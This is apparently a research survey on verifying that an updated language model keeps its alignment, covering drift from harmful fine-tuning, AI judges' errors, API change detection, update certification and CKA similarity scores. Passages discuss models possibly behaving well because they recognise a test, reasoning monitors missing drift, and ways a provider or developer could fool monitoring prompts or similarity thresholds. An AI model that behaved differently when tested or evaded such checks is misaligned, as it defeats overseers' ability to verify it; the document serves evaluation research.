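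A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, fully harmful training lowered the combined score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points. Training on a second topic, risky financial advice, lowered Llama's self-interest score by 41 points and Qwen's by 6 with reasoning on, though the Qwen result is marginal.

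### Why reasoning conceals the drift

Even a little reasoning reduces the measured drift. Kaplan cut off Qwen's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer. At a harmful share of 75%, the self-interest drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens, even though most of the reasoning was unfinished. At a harmful share of 100%, 256 tokens reduced the drift from 40 points to 20, and longer reasoning never brought it below about 16.

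Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or one repeated sentence. At a harmful share of 75%, the drift was 23 points with nothing before the answer, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore matters, but the evidence that filler helps at all is weaker, because its advantage over no reasoning was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons.

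The model's reasoning rarely showed bad intentions that were missing from its answers. In the copy trained on 75% harmful advice, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies. A monitor that read the reasoning would probably have missed the drift too.

Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the original safety training. Finally, reasoning raised the aligned rate of even the copy trained on correct advice from 84% to 97%, which left less room for differences to show. This ceiling can't explain most of a 30-point gap. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation, but Kaplan hasn't run that experiment.

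The models may also have behaved well because they recognised a test. Two AI judges rated the probes 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like test questions. The most test-like self-interest questions showed no more or less drift than the others, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the unmodified Qwen's prompt. References to being tested then appeared in the model's reasoning on 75% of probes, compared with 11–15% for the unmodified model and the medical fine-tunes in the ordinary test. Its answers didn't drift. Kaplan finds this reassuring, but a model that behaves well because it recognises a test would produce the same result.

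The study covers two small models, two training topics and chat questions only, with a single training run at most doses. None of the models was trying to hide its drift. Scores also varied by up to 3 points between servers, and the bound of 2.9 points for Qwen with reasoning on doesn't include this variation. That bound is probably also too tight because Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens, the same copy showed a detectable drift of 4.4 points.

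### When a judge's errors cancel

AI judges make mistakes, but Kaplan argues that a constant bias cancels in a drift test, because the same judge scores both versions and one score is subtracted from the other. This is mostly right. Suppose a judge flags a share s of the misaligned answers and wrongly flags a share f of the aligned ones. If the true misaligned rate is m, the measured rate is f + (s − f) × m. Subtracting one version's measured rate from the other's removes the constant f, but the drift is still multiplied by s − f.

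*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%. If s is 0.9 and f is 0.3, a true rise in misalignment from 5% to 15% is measured as a rise from 33% to 39%. The measured change is in the right direction, but it is 6 points instead of 10. With this judge, a test that can detect a measured drift of 3.2 points can detect a true drift only if it is at least 5.3 points.

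Errors don't cancel if the update changes the judge's error rates. Suppose 5% of answers are misaligned both before and after an update, and the judge always catches 90% of them. If the new version has a brusque style that makes the judge wrongly flag 6% of aligned answers instead of 2%, the measured rate rises from 6.4% to 10.2%, a drift of 3.8 points caused only by the change in tone. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that unequal errors can also reverse a comparison, making the worse version look better. For the same reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes comparing models as more fragile than scoring one.

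Kaplan's checks do not rule this out. The judge gave 98.5% of replies the same label when it scored them twice, but a judge can be consistently wrong. The null test, which Kaplan also cites, compares a version with itself, so it can't show whether an update changes the judge's error rates. A modest change in those rates can't explain a 30-point drift, which a second AI judge from a different model family also found, but a 3-point drift would need more evidence.

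The best remedy is for people to label a random sample of answers from each version, so that evaluators can estimate the judge's error rates for each version and correct for them. The correction adds uncertainty. In the case study in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, it moved the result in the right direction, but the interval was too wide for the corrected result to replace direct ratings. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for certifying that a failure rate is below a limit despite an imperfect judge. Having to estimate the judge's error rates made the test considerably less powerful than it would be if the rates were known exactly.

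The judge may also change between the two tests. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as the judge. The main measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, although a fault in the set-up could also produce the zeros. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping the verified version's answers and rescoring them alongside the new ones.

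### Changes in deployed models

Chen and colleagues' 2023 study provided early evidence that commercial models can change substantially within months. Between March and June, the share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, while for GPT-3.5 it rose from 2% to 8%. GPT-3.5 also changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey. When the researchers gave the same snapshot the survey twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one, so noise explains little of the shift. OpenAI offered these snapshots under separate names, so users could choose between them.

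*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT-5 responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, using another AI model to play the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. The researchers compared their October 2025 results with those from an earlier benchmark, run in August with the same 14 opening prompts. Both tests reached the model through OpenAI's programming interface under the same name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back. By October, the helpful behaviours were more common, by a similar margin.

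Fourteen conversations are too few for a precise estimate, and GPT-5 graded this comparison. But GPT-4o's scores stayed about the same over the two months, so a change in the grading or set-up is an unlikely explanation. The name contains "latest", so OpenAI hadn't promised a fixed model. Although the change was an improvement, a verdict from August would have been wrong by October.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT application. An evaluator who tests the verified version through one and the current version through the other could mistake this difference for drift.

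### Testing whether two models differ at all

*Model equality testing* uses fewer resources and doesn't need a judge, but it tests only whether two models produce different distributions of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect a sample of completions from each model on the same prompts and count how many positions in each pair of completions hold the same token. If the models are identical, completions from different models should match about as often as completions from the same model. The test statistic is the average match within the first sample, plus the average match within the second, minus twice the average match between them. Shuffling the completions between the two samples many times shows how large the statistic would be by chance.

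The result does not show whether a change is harmful. In the earlier example of refusing, hedging and complying, treating each answer as one token gives a statistic of 0.017 for successor A and 0.020 for successor B. By this measure B has changed more, even though only A has become more likely to comply.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 completions per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting alterations such as quantization. It could also use prompts taken from Wikipedia to detect fine-tuning on computer code, so the prompts needn't match the subject of the update. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve a model, and found that 11 produced different text from the Llama weights Meta released.

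Other researchers had less success. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test's detection rate for quantization of a smaller model was usually only about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Different serving software could also make identical models appear different. Neither a positive nor a negative result therefore proves whether a provider has changed the weights.

Token probabilities allow a far more sensitive test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token and compare the average log probabilities over time. They could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, although LoRA updates were harder. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for model equality testing. They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes,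 34 of them in open-weight models. They flagged only large shifts, so they may have missed smaller ones. They report responses from four providers, none of which confirmed a specific change, though one said it makes changes regularly.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned these probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore presents a method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, an unchanged model keeps alternating between them, but even a tiny change in the weights can make it return the same one every time. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had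 redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

Neither method can distinguish a harmful update from a harmless one, or new weights from new hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest running theirs often as a cheap check, and investigating more fully when it detects a change. A provider could evade the check by recognising the monitoring prompt and returning the old probabilities, though other prompts might then reveal inconsistencies.

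## Certifying that an update changed only what it was meant to change

A useful update changes some answers, so a test for any difference between two models will flag it. If a developer trains a model on medicine, many of its medical answers should change, and any limit on total change that allowed this would also allow unwanted changes to its legal answers. Usama and Qadir propose that the developer declare in advance where the update will act, and that an auditor then measure how many decisions change everywhere else.

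### Regression tests and churn

Software engineers use regression tests to check that a new version still does what the old one did. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a regression-testing tool for text classifiers. The tool stores the old version's answers on a fixed set of inputs, some with harmless alterations such as extra spaces, and can block a release if the new version handles the alterations worse. In one test, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 46% to 73%. But among examples that both versions classified correctly, the share that kept the same answer when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

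*Churn* is the share of decisions that differ between two versions of a model, whether or not they are right. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) points out that a model with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91% may disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases. The *negative flip rate*, from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), counts only the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. That paper divides by all cases, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old version got right. The second method gives a higher rate for the same update, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

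Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed language models can match the original's accuracy even when many individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), the median churn across 1,707 comparisons was about five times the median change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

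None of these measures takes account of where the developer wanted the model to change.

### Declaring the change in advance

The method of Usama and Qadir has five steps.

1. Before training, the developer defines the *envelope*, the region of inputs where the update should act. This can be a rule, such as "medical questions", or a description that a fixed AI judge applies. The developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the definition, which would no longer match if anyone edited the definition later.
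2. The developer trains the update.
3. The auditor runs both versions on the same sample of traffic and records their decisions. Nobody needs to know the correct answers.
4. The auditor counts the decisions that changed outside the envelope.
5. The auditor issues a certificate if a statistical test shows that the rate of such changes is below a chosen tolerance, such as 5%.

Without the first step, a developer could define the envelope to include whatever had changed and report no unwanted change. An envelope that covered nearly everything would be just as uninformative, so a certificate should also report the share of traffic the envelope covers.

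The *footprint* is the set of inputs on which the decision changed. *Leakage* is the share of inputs outside the envelope on which the decision changed, and *containment* is the share of all changed decisions that fall inside the envelope. If the envelope covers a share m of traffic, the total rate of disagreement is

m × (rate of change inside) + (1 − m) × leakage.

In the test of the Qwen medical update, 18.4% of the questions were medical. The update changed 22.1% of the medical decisions and 9.9% of the others. Out of 10,000 questions, that is about 407 changes inside the envelope and 808 outside it. Total disagreement is therefore about 12%, and containment is 407/1,215, or 33.5%. Even with no leakage, the update would have changed 4.1% of all decisions and failed a rule that capped total disagreement at 4%.

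### A test that stays valid while people watch it

Operators will want to check results as they arrive and stop once the update looks safe. Ordinary confidence bounds assume a sample size fixed in advance, and repeated checking makes them unreliable. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly 2%, so none should have been certified as leaking less than 2%. When they recalculated a standard 95% bound after every five samples and stopped as soon as it fell below 2%, 33% of these updates were certified.

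Their solution is like a bet that leakage is below 2%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. In the simplest version, each unchanged decision multiplies the stake by 1/0.98, and a changed decision reduces it to zero. If leakage is exactly 2%, the bet is fair, because a 98% chance of multiplying the stake by 1/0.98 leaves its expected value the same. If leakage is higher, the auditor loses on average. So if leakage is 2% or higher, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the auditor checks. The auditor therefore certifies the update when the stake reaches 20, which takes 149 samples if no decision changes.

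A single changed decision would end that bet, so the actual test divides the stake among ten bets, nine of which can survive some changes. It needs 172 samples if no decision changes, and a median of 1,070 if leakage is half the tolerance. In the simulation it wrongly certified 3.3% of the updates with 2% leakage. The guarantee holds if the samples are independent draws from the traffic and nobody used them to train or select the update.

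### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir tested models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. They treated the answer letter a model gave the highest probability as its decision. They trained medical and legal updates on 2,000 questions each. They also trained a policy update that taught models to file science and technology news under business.

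*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) first measured how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The paper explains that the order can depend on which requests the computer processes together in a batch. If two answers are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. Across six models, re-batching alone changed between 0.4% and 1.2% of letter decisions. This *self-disagreement floor* is the lowest leakage that the test could certify.

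The updates changed far more than they were meant to. The table gives results for LoRA training on the two main models. Its last two columns cover only questions outside the envelope.

| Model and update | Leakage | Containment | Decisions that switched between right and wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, medical | 9.9% | 33.5% | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Qwen 7B, legal | 9.5% | 24.0% | 7.4% | +0.2 |
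| Qwen 7B, policy | 21.8% | 9.7% | 18.0% | −10.5 |
| Llama 8B, medical | 15.9% | 25.2% | 12.6% | +0.8 |
| Llama 8B, legal | 15.6% | 22.3% | 11.8% | −0.5 |
| Llama 8B, policy | 30.5% | 7.6% | 23.7% | −11.0 |

Only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by the medical, legal and policy updates were inside the envelope. For the medical and legal updates, average accuracy hid most of the changes outside it. The Qwen medical update changed about 4.4% of the decisions outside medicine from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong, which gives the net gain of 1.1 points. It changed another 2.2% from one wrong answer to another, which the negative flip rate would also miss.

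The policy figures are partly an artefact of the training data. The news questions always listed business as option C, and the models learned to prefer that letter. In both models, more than 80% of the changes outside the envelope were switches to C. Shuffling the options during training removed the loss of accuracy and cut leakage to 7.9% for Qwen and 11.4% for Llama.

A description of the update's subject barely helped predict which other decisions would change. For the medical and legal updates, the best predictor from the old model was how close it had been to choosing a different answer. These updates changed 50–60% of near-ties but at most 0.4% of the most confident decisions. A short pilot run of the training also predicted the changes well. But a developer who used these predictions to widen the envelope would have to declare 19–40% of all traffic to reduce leakage to 5%.

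### Leakage and KL divergence

Across 256 trained variants, leakage had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the KL divergence between the two versions' answers to inputs outside the envelope, which the update should leave alone. *RL's Razor* instead measured KL on the new task.

The relation is weaker in the range where certification is decided. Among variants with less than 6% leakage, the rank correlation was 0.74, and variants with a KL between 0.01 and 0.03 nats leaked from 1.4% to 5.2%. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) helps explain why. A small change to a model shifts the gap between its top two answers in proportion to the size of the change, while KL grows with the square of that size. Quadrupling the KL therefore only about doubles the number of changed decisions. The conversion from KL to changed decisions varied fourfold across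 models and types of text.

Total variation tracked the rate of changed decisions better than KL did. In 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, that rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation. A developer who wants to limit changed decisions would do better to set the limit in total variation than in KL.

Neither figure shows which answers got worse. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict negative flips in real updates of open models. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while KL and related signals helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every task or every update.

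### Anchoring an update to the old model

If leakage follows the KL outside the envelope, training can limit that KL directly. *Anchoring* adds a penalty to the training objective, equal to a weight β times the average KL divergence from the old model's answers on a set of unlabelled prompts. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues studied this idea earlier in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021), showing that training a model to imitate its predecessor's predictions is equivalent to training it under a limit on churn.

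With β set to 1, anchoring cut the leakage of the Qwen medical update from 9.9% to 3.3% and that of the Llama policy update from 30.5% to 2.7%. No LoRA update passed certification at a tolerance of 5% without anchoring. With anchoring and a suitable β, the medical, legal and policy updates all passed on both main models, after 200 to 1,750 samples. The results held up on questions that Usama and Qadir had reserved until the end, and anchored updates to a 72-billion-parameter model also passed.

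Anchoring preserved the large policy change but reduced the small medical gain on Qwen from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. It also suppresses useful side effects, such as the higher accuracy outside medicine, because the penalty applies to improvements as well as damage.

Scaling the Qwen policy update down to a quarter of its size reduced leakage to 4.4%, but it also weakened the intended change. The share of science and technology articles that moved to business rose by only 36 points instead of 83. Anchoring on general chat text barely helped, whereas multiple-choice questions from other sources worked nearly as well as questions from the test domains. The anchor prompts therefore have to match the format of the traffic the developer wants to protect.

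### Where certification fails

Even with anchoring, a Mistral model leaked too much to pass reliably, and full fine-tuning passed only at a very low learning rate.

A low average can also hide a large change in one small area. Usama and Qadir trained Qwen with anchoring to accept 400 false facts. Leakage was only 5.3% overall, but the update changed 89% of the answers to closely related questions about other subjects. An alignment verdict could fail in the same way if a model began to comply with one rare kind of dangerous request, so such requests need a separate test with enough samples.

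No update could be certified on open-ended chat, even at a tolerance of 10%. According to an AI judge, ordinary updates changed 40–51% of responses and anchored updates changed 23–40%. Re-batching alone changes the substance of 11–21% of responses. One different word early in a long response can change the rest of it.

*Batch-invariant* computation removes this noise by always adding numbers in the same order. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that it slows models substantially and suggests that this is why engineers use it mainly for debugging and verification. An audit is a form of verification, so the slowdown may be acceptable. But removing this noise would not be enough, because even with identical batches, a tiny random change to the weights altered the substance of 23% of Qwen's responses and 28% of Llama's. Almost any update would therefore seem to leak heavily, even if its effects were no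 more meaningful than random noise.

Short answers are easier to certify. Usama and Qadir tested six anchored updates on multiple-choice questions, with the models writing out their answers. The updates changed 1.6–3.4% of the answers, and all six could be certified at 5%.

### Certifying that a model has not become worse

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) introduces DISCERN, which tests whether an update has made a model less accurate. Two models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they give different answers, so if the old and new models disagree on 0.5% of traffic, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 0.5 percentage points, and nobody has to check any answers. If they disagree more often, people label only a sample of the disagreements.

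With a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of the audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. Where disagreement was above 1%, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled all the traffic. Most of these experiments used simple classifiers, and the largest language model had 1.4 billion parameters. The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended answers scored by a judge, which many tests of dispositions use.

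The Qwen medical update shows how the two certificates differ. Its total disagreement of about 12% is too high for DISCERN's label-free step. With enough labels, DISCERN would probably approve the update, because accuracy rose both inside and outside medicine. A test for 5% leakage rejects it, because the update changed nearly a tenth of the decisions it should have left alone.

An overall result can also hide a decline in one group of cases. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) therefore test each group separately and keep the old model unless the new one passes in all of them. They simulated an update that was slightly worse than allowed in one of 32 groups, with 512 examples in each. A rule that released the update unless it detected harm did so in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that required evidence of acceptable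 performance in every group released it in 2.6%. In their experiments with real images of digits, however, the stricter rule kept the old model every time because there was too little data to certify the new one.

### Changed decisions and changed values

Leakage counts changed decisions, good or bad, and does not measure values. Usama and Qadir also ran their benchmark questions on ten public fine-tunes of Qwen and Llama. The fine-tune that changed the fewest decisions, 6.1%, was a Qwen model trained to stop refusing requests. The other nine changed between 8% and 14%. The benchmark contained ordinary knowledge and classification questions, so it could not show that the model had stopped refusing requests, the change that matters most for an alignment verdict.

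Testing both versions on harmful requests would fill that gap, but the direction of each change still matters. On 720 unsafe prompts, one run of the medical update changed 2.1% of Qwen's refusal decisions and 1.9% of Llama's, compared with 1.0% and 0.3% from re-batching alone. More than half of Qwen's changes were from refusing to complying, while nearly all of Llama's were new refusals. So although the two leakage rates are almost the same, Llama became more cautious and Qwen became slightly less cautious than before.

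## Similarity scores for internal representations

Kaplan's medical experiment showed that a model's activations can shift while its answers stay the same, so an evaluator who can read both versions' activations should compare them as well as the answers. One common tool is a *representational similarity index*, which expresses how similar two layers are as a single number.

### Comparing relationships instead of neurons

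Two networks trained from different random starting weights may both learn to recognise French, but one may use neuron 12 and the other a mixture of fifty neurons. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this lack of a natural correspondence between neurons as a key difficulty in comparing networks. The layers may also differ in width, as is often the case when a smaller model is distilled from a larger one.

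A similarity index avoids the problem by comparing how similar the activations for different inputs are within each network. Suppose the verified version has similar activations for two requests about poison and different ones for a request for a poem. The score depends on whether the current version has the same pattern, regardless of which neurons produce it.

A fine-tuned model usually has the same neurons as the verified version, so evaluators can often compare the two by subtracting their activations. They need a similarity index more when a developer has retrained, distilled or pruned the model, but researchers also use these indices for ordinary fine-tuning.

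### How CKA works

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which became the most popular index. Computing its linear form takes four steps.

1. Put the same probes to both versions and record the activations of one layer. The result is a matrix X for the verified version and a matrix Y for the current one, with a row for each probe and a column for each neuron.
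2. Center each column by subtracting its average, so that a constant offset in a neuron has no effect.
3. Within each version, take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives two square matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, in which a large positive entry means that two probes produce similar activations.
4. Treat K and L as two long lists of numbers and calculate the cosine of the angle between them.

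As a formula,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two patterns of similarity are the same apart from their overall scale, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four probes produce activations of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the verified version. In the current version, the second neuron's activations have doubled. Each neuron's activations average zero in both versions, so they need no centering. The numerator of the formula is 4² + 8² = 80 and the denominator is √32 × √272 = 93.3, so CKA is 0.86. If both neurons' activations had doubled, or the neurons had only swapped places, CKA would be 1.

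CKA therefore stays the same when the activations are uniformly scaled, rotated or reflected, or when the neurons are reordered. This avoids one problem with weight distance, since the tenfold rescaling of a ReLU network that produced a relative weight distance of 6.4 leaves CKA at exactly 1. But CKA falls if neurons scale by different amounts, even when the next layer's weights adjust to cancel the difference.

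*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) ignores those unequal scalings too. It finds weighted combinations of neurons in each network whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the probes, and averages the correlations. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any index that ignores as much as CCA does gives the same result for every pair of networks once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are probes (provided the activations are linearly independent). For a layer of 4,096 neurons, CCA would need more than 4,096 probes to tell networks apart. *Procrustes distance* rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap.

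### High scores for unrelated activations

CKA also gives inflated scores when layers are wide and probes are few, though less so than CCA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the CKA score of two unrelated random matrices. If each matrix has N probes and P neurons, the formula simplifies to P/(P + N + 1). With 4,096 neurons, the score is about 0.95 for 200 probes and 0.29 for 10,000.

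The bias comes from the diagonals of K and L, which hold each probe's similarity to itself. Those entries are never negative, so they raise the similarity score even when the two networks' representations are unrelated. A *debiased* estimator removes their contribution, ranges from −1 to 1, and stays near zero for random matrices of any width.

Murphy and colleagues compared brain recordings with the activations of image-recognition networks. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images, ordinary CKA changed little, while the debiased version fell to zero. Evaluators can run the same check on two model versions by shuffling the order of the probes for one of them. If the score stays high, it is weak evidence that the versions represent the same probes similarly.

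### Low scores for networks that behave alike

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving some of the activations far enough in one direction can bring CKA close to zero. Moving the activations for a single probe can be enough. If that probe started at a typical distance from the average, the score falls towards about √d/n, where n is the number of probes and d is the effective number of dimensions in the original activations. With 1,000 probes and 100 dimensions, that is 0.01, even though the activations for the other 999 probes have not moved relative to one another. If the next layer's weights map the direction of the shift to zero, the network's output doesn't change.

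Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dominant data points, without any manipulation, caused high CKA scores between the later layers of large networks. Evaluators should therefore check whether the score depends on a few probe inputs, for example by removing those with the largest activations and recalculating.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a layer uses two features with uncorrelated activations of equal size. One network has M neurons for the first feature and one for the second. The other has one neuron for the first feature and M for the second. Each network divides the outgoing weight among its duplicate neurons, so the two give identical outputs on every input. The CKA between their layers is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.80 when M is 2, 0.20 when M is 10 and 0.02 when M is 100.

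Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, under certain conditions, removing the duplicates and the differences in scale returns the score to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to copy neurons a hundred times, so a low score between a model and its fine-tuned successor probably means that the internal representations have changed substantially. A low score is weaker evidence of a change in behaviour if a developer has retrained or distilled the model.

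CKA can also overstate how similar two models are, which is the more serious error when relying on an old verdict. Davari and colleagues devised an optimization procedure that raises or lowers CKA with little effect on a network's behaviour. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they could set the scores of several layers to values chosen in advance. In principle, a developer required to keep CKA above a threshold could raise the score without reversing the change in behaviour that had lowered it.

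### Tests against known differences

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity scores respond to changes that affect what a network can do. They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its *principal components*, the independent directions in which activations vary, starting with the directions of least variation. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier to predict a text's sentiment from the remaining activations. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

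| Index | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier started at 80% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%, so CKA missed the loss of more than half of the accuracy above chance. Projection-weighted CCA responded soonest but was too sensitive to the random seed. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

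The threshold in this test is lenient for comparing versions, because a fine-tuned model should resemble its parent much more closely than two separately trained models resemble each other. An evaluator who set the threshold with a null test would detect the deletions sooner. But CKA would still change little, because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. Suppose ten directions have a variance of 10 each and a hundred have a variance of 1 each. Deleting all hundred removes half of the total variance but lowers CKA only to √(1,000/1,100), or 0.95. If a model represents the harmfulness of a request along one of those low-variance directions, deleting that direction would barely affect the score.

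Across a larger set of tests, Ding and colleagues found Procrustes distance the most consistent of the indices. In some tests with unfamiliar data, however, no index predicted differences in accuracy better than chance. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes a later benchmark that tested more than 20 indices against differences in models' accuracy and predictions, and none was consistently best.

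*Model stitching* also tests whether two networks work alike. It connects the early layers of one to the later layers of the other and checks whether the combination still performs the task. In experiments with image classifiers, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that results from a variant of CKA could differ substantially from those of stitching. The paper also notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so a score of 0.9 does not show how much behaviour has changed.

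### Why small changes hardly register

CKA is a cosine, which is almost flat near its maximum of 1, so small changes have little effect on it. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if the centered similarity matrix changes by a fraction ε of its size, 1 − CKA is at most 2ε². This bound limits the drop from a 10% change to 0.02, but the largest drop such a change can actually cause is about 0.005. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) derives a similar squared relation for random disturbances in the distances between inputs, where a 10% disturbance also lowers the score by about 0.005.

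Evaluators can make the scale easier to read by reporting √(2(1 − CKA)), the distance between the two similarity matrices after scaling both to length 1. On this scale, a CKA of 0.995 becomes a change of 10%, and 0.98 becomes 20%.

A large change confined to a few probes is also hard to detect. Suppose an update flips the sign of every activation for 10 of 1,000 probes. In the similarity matrix, the entries that pair a flipped probe with an unflipped one change sign, and the rest stay the same. The changed entries make up 2 × 10 × 990 / 1,000,000, or 1.98%, of the matrix. If the squared similarities are spread evenly over the matrix, each changed entry subtracts its share of the score instead of adding it, so CKA is about 1 − 2 × 0.0198 = 0.96. If most of the similarity lies on the diagonal, the score is even closer to 1.

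Those ten probes could be all the questions in the set about one kind of dangerous request. Testing them alone would not reveal the change in this example, because reversing every activation is a reflection and CKA doesn't change under reflection, so the score would be exactly 1. Mixing them with ten unaffected probes would lower the score to about zero, if the similarities are again spread evenly.

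The choice of probes also matters in practice. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images and found that the CKA between two models could vary considerably between sets. On sets of images from a single domain, such as one kind of object, similarity was strongly related to differences in task performance. This relation varied widely on mixed sets and was consistently weak on specialised ones.

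### High scores across a model's descendants

Because CKA often stays high through further training, researchers use it to identify models derived from someone else's model. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B with its descendants and with unrelated models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. At layer 18, the average CKA with Llama 2 7B was 0.997 for the descendants and 0.222 for the unrelated models. The low score for unrelated models suggests that the bias from using few probes is much smaller for real activations than for random numbers.

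*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies CKA to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. It uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and records how the attention shifts within each pair. The paper gives both methods' scores for six models derived from Llama 2 7B.

| Derived model | Tokens of further training | REEF | AttnDiff |
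|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.9950 | 0.9989 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9986 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 | 0.9985 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.9974 | 0.9963 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.9947 | 0.9890 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.9962 | 0.9856 |

Llemma, a mathematics model, had 140,000 times as much further training as the finance model, but its REEF score was slightly higher. AttnDiff scores fall as training increases, but only by 0.013 over the whole range.

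Llama-2-chat is the most relevant descendant for judging alignment, because Meta trained it to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests, while the base model, Llama 2 7B, is a text predictor without that training. Llama-2-chat is one of the descendants in the REEF comparison, which had an average similarity to the base model of 0.993 at corresponding layers. If CKA can stay this high when a developer adds safety training, it could also stay high when someone removes that training. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model's alignment is unchanged.

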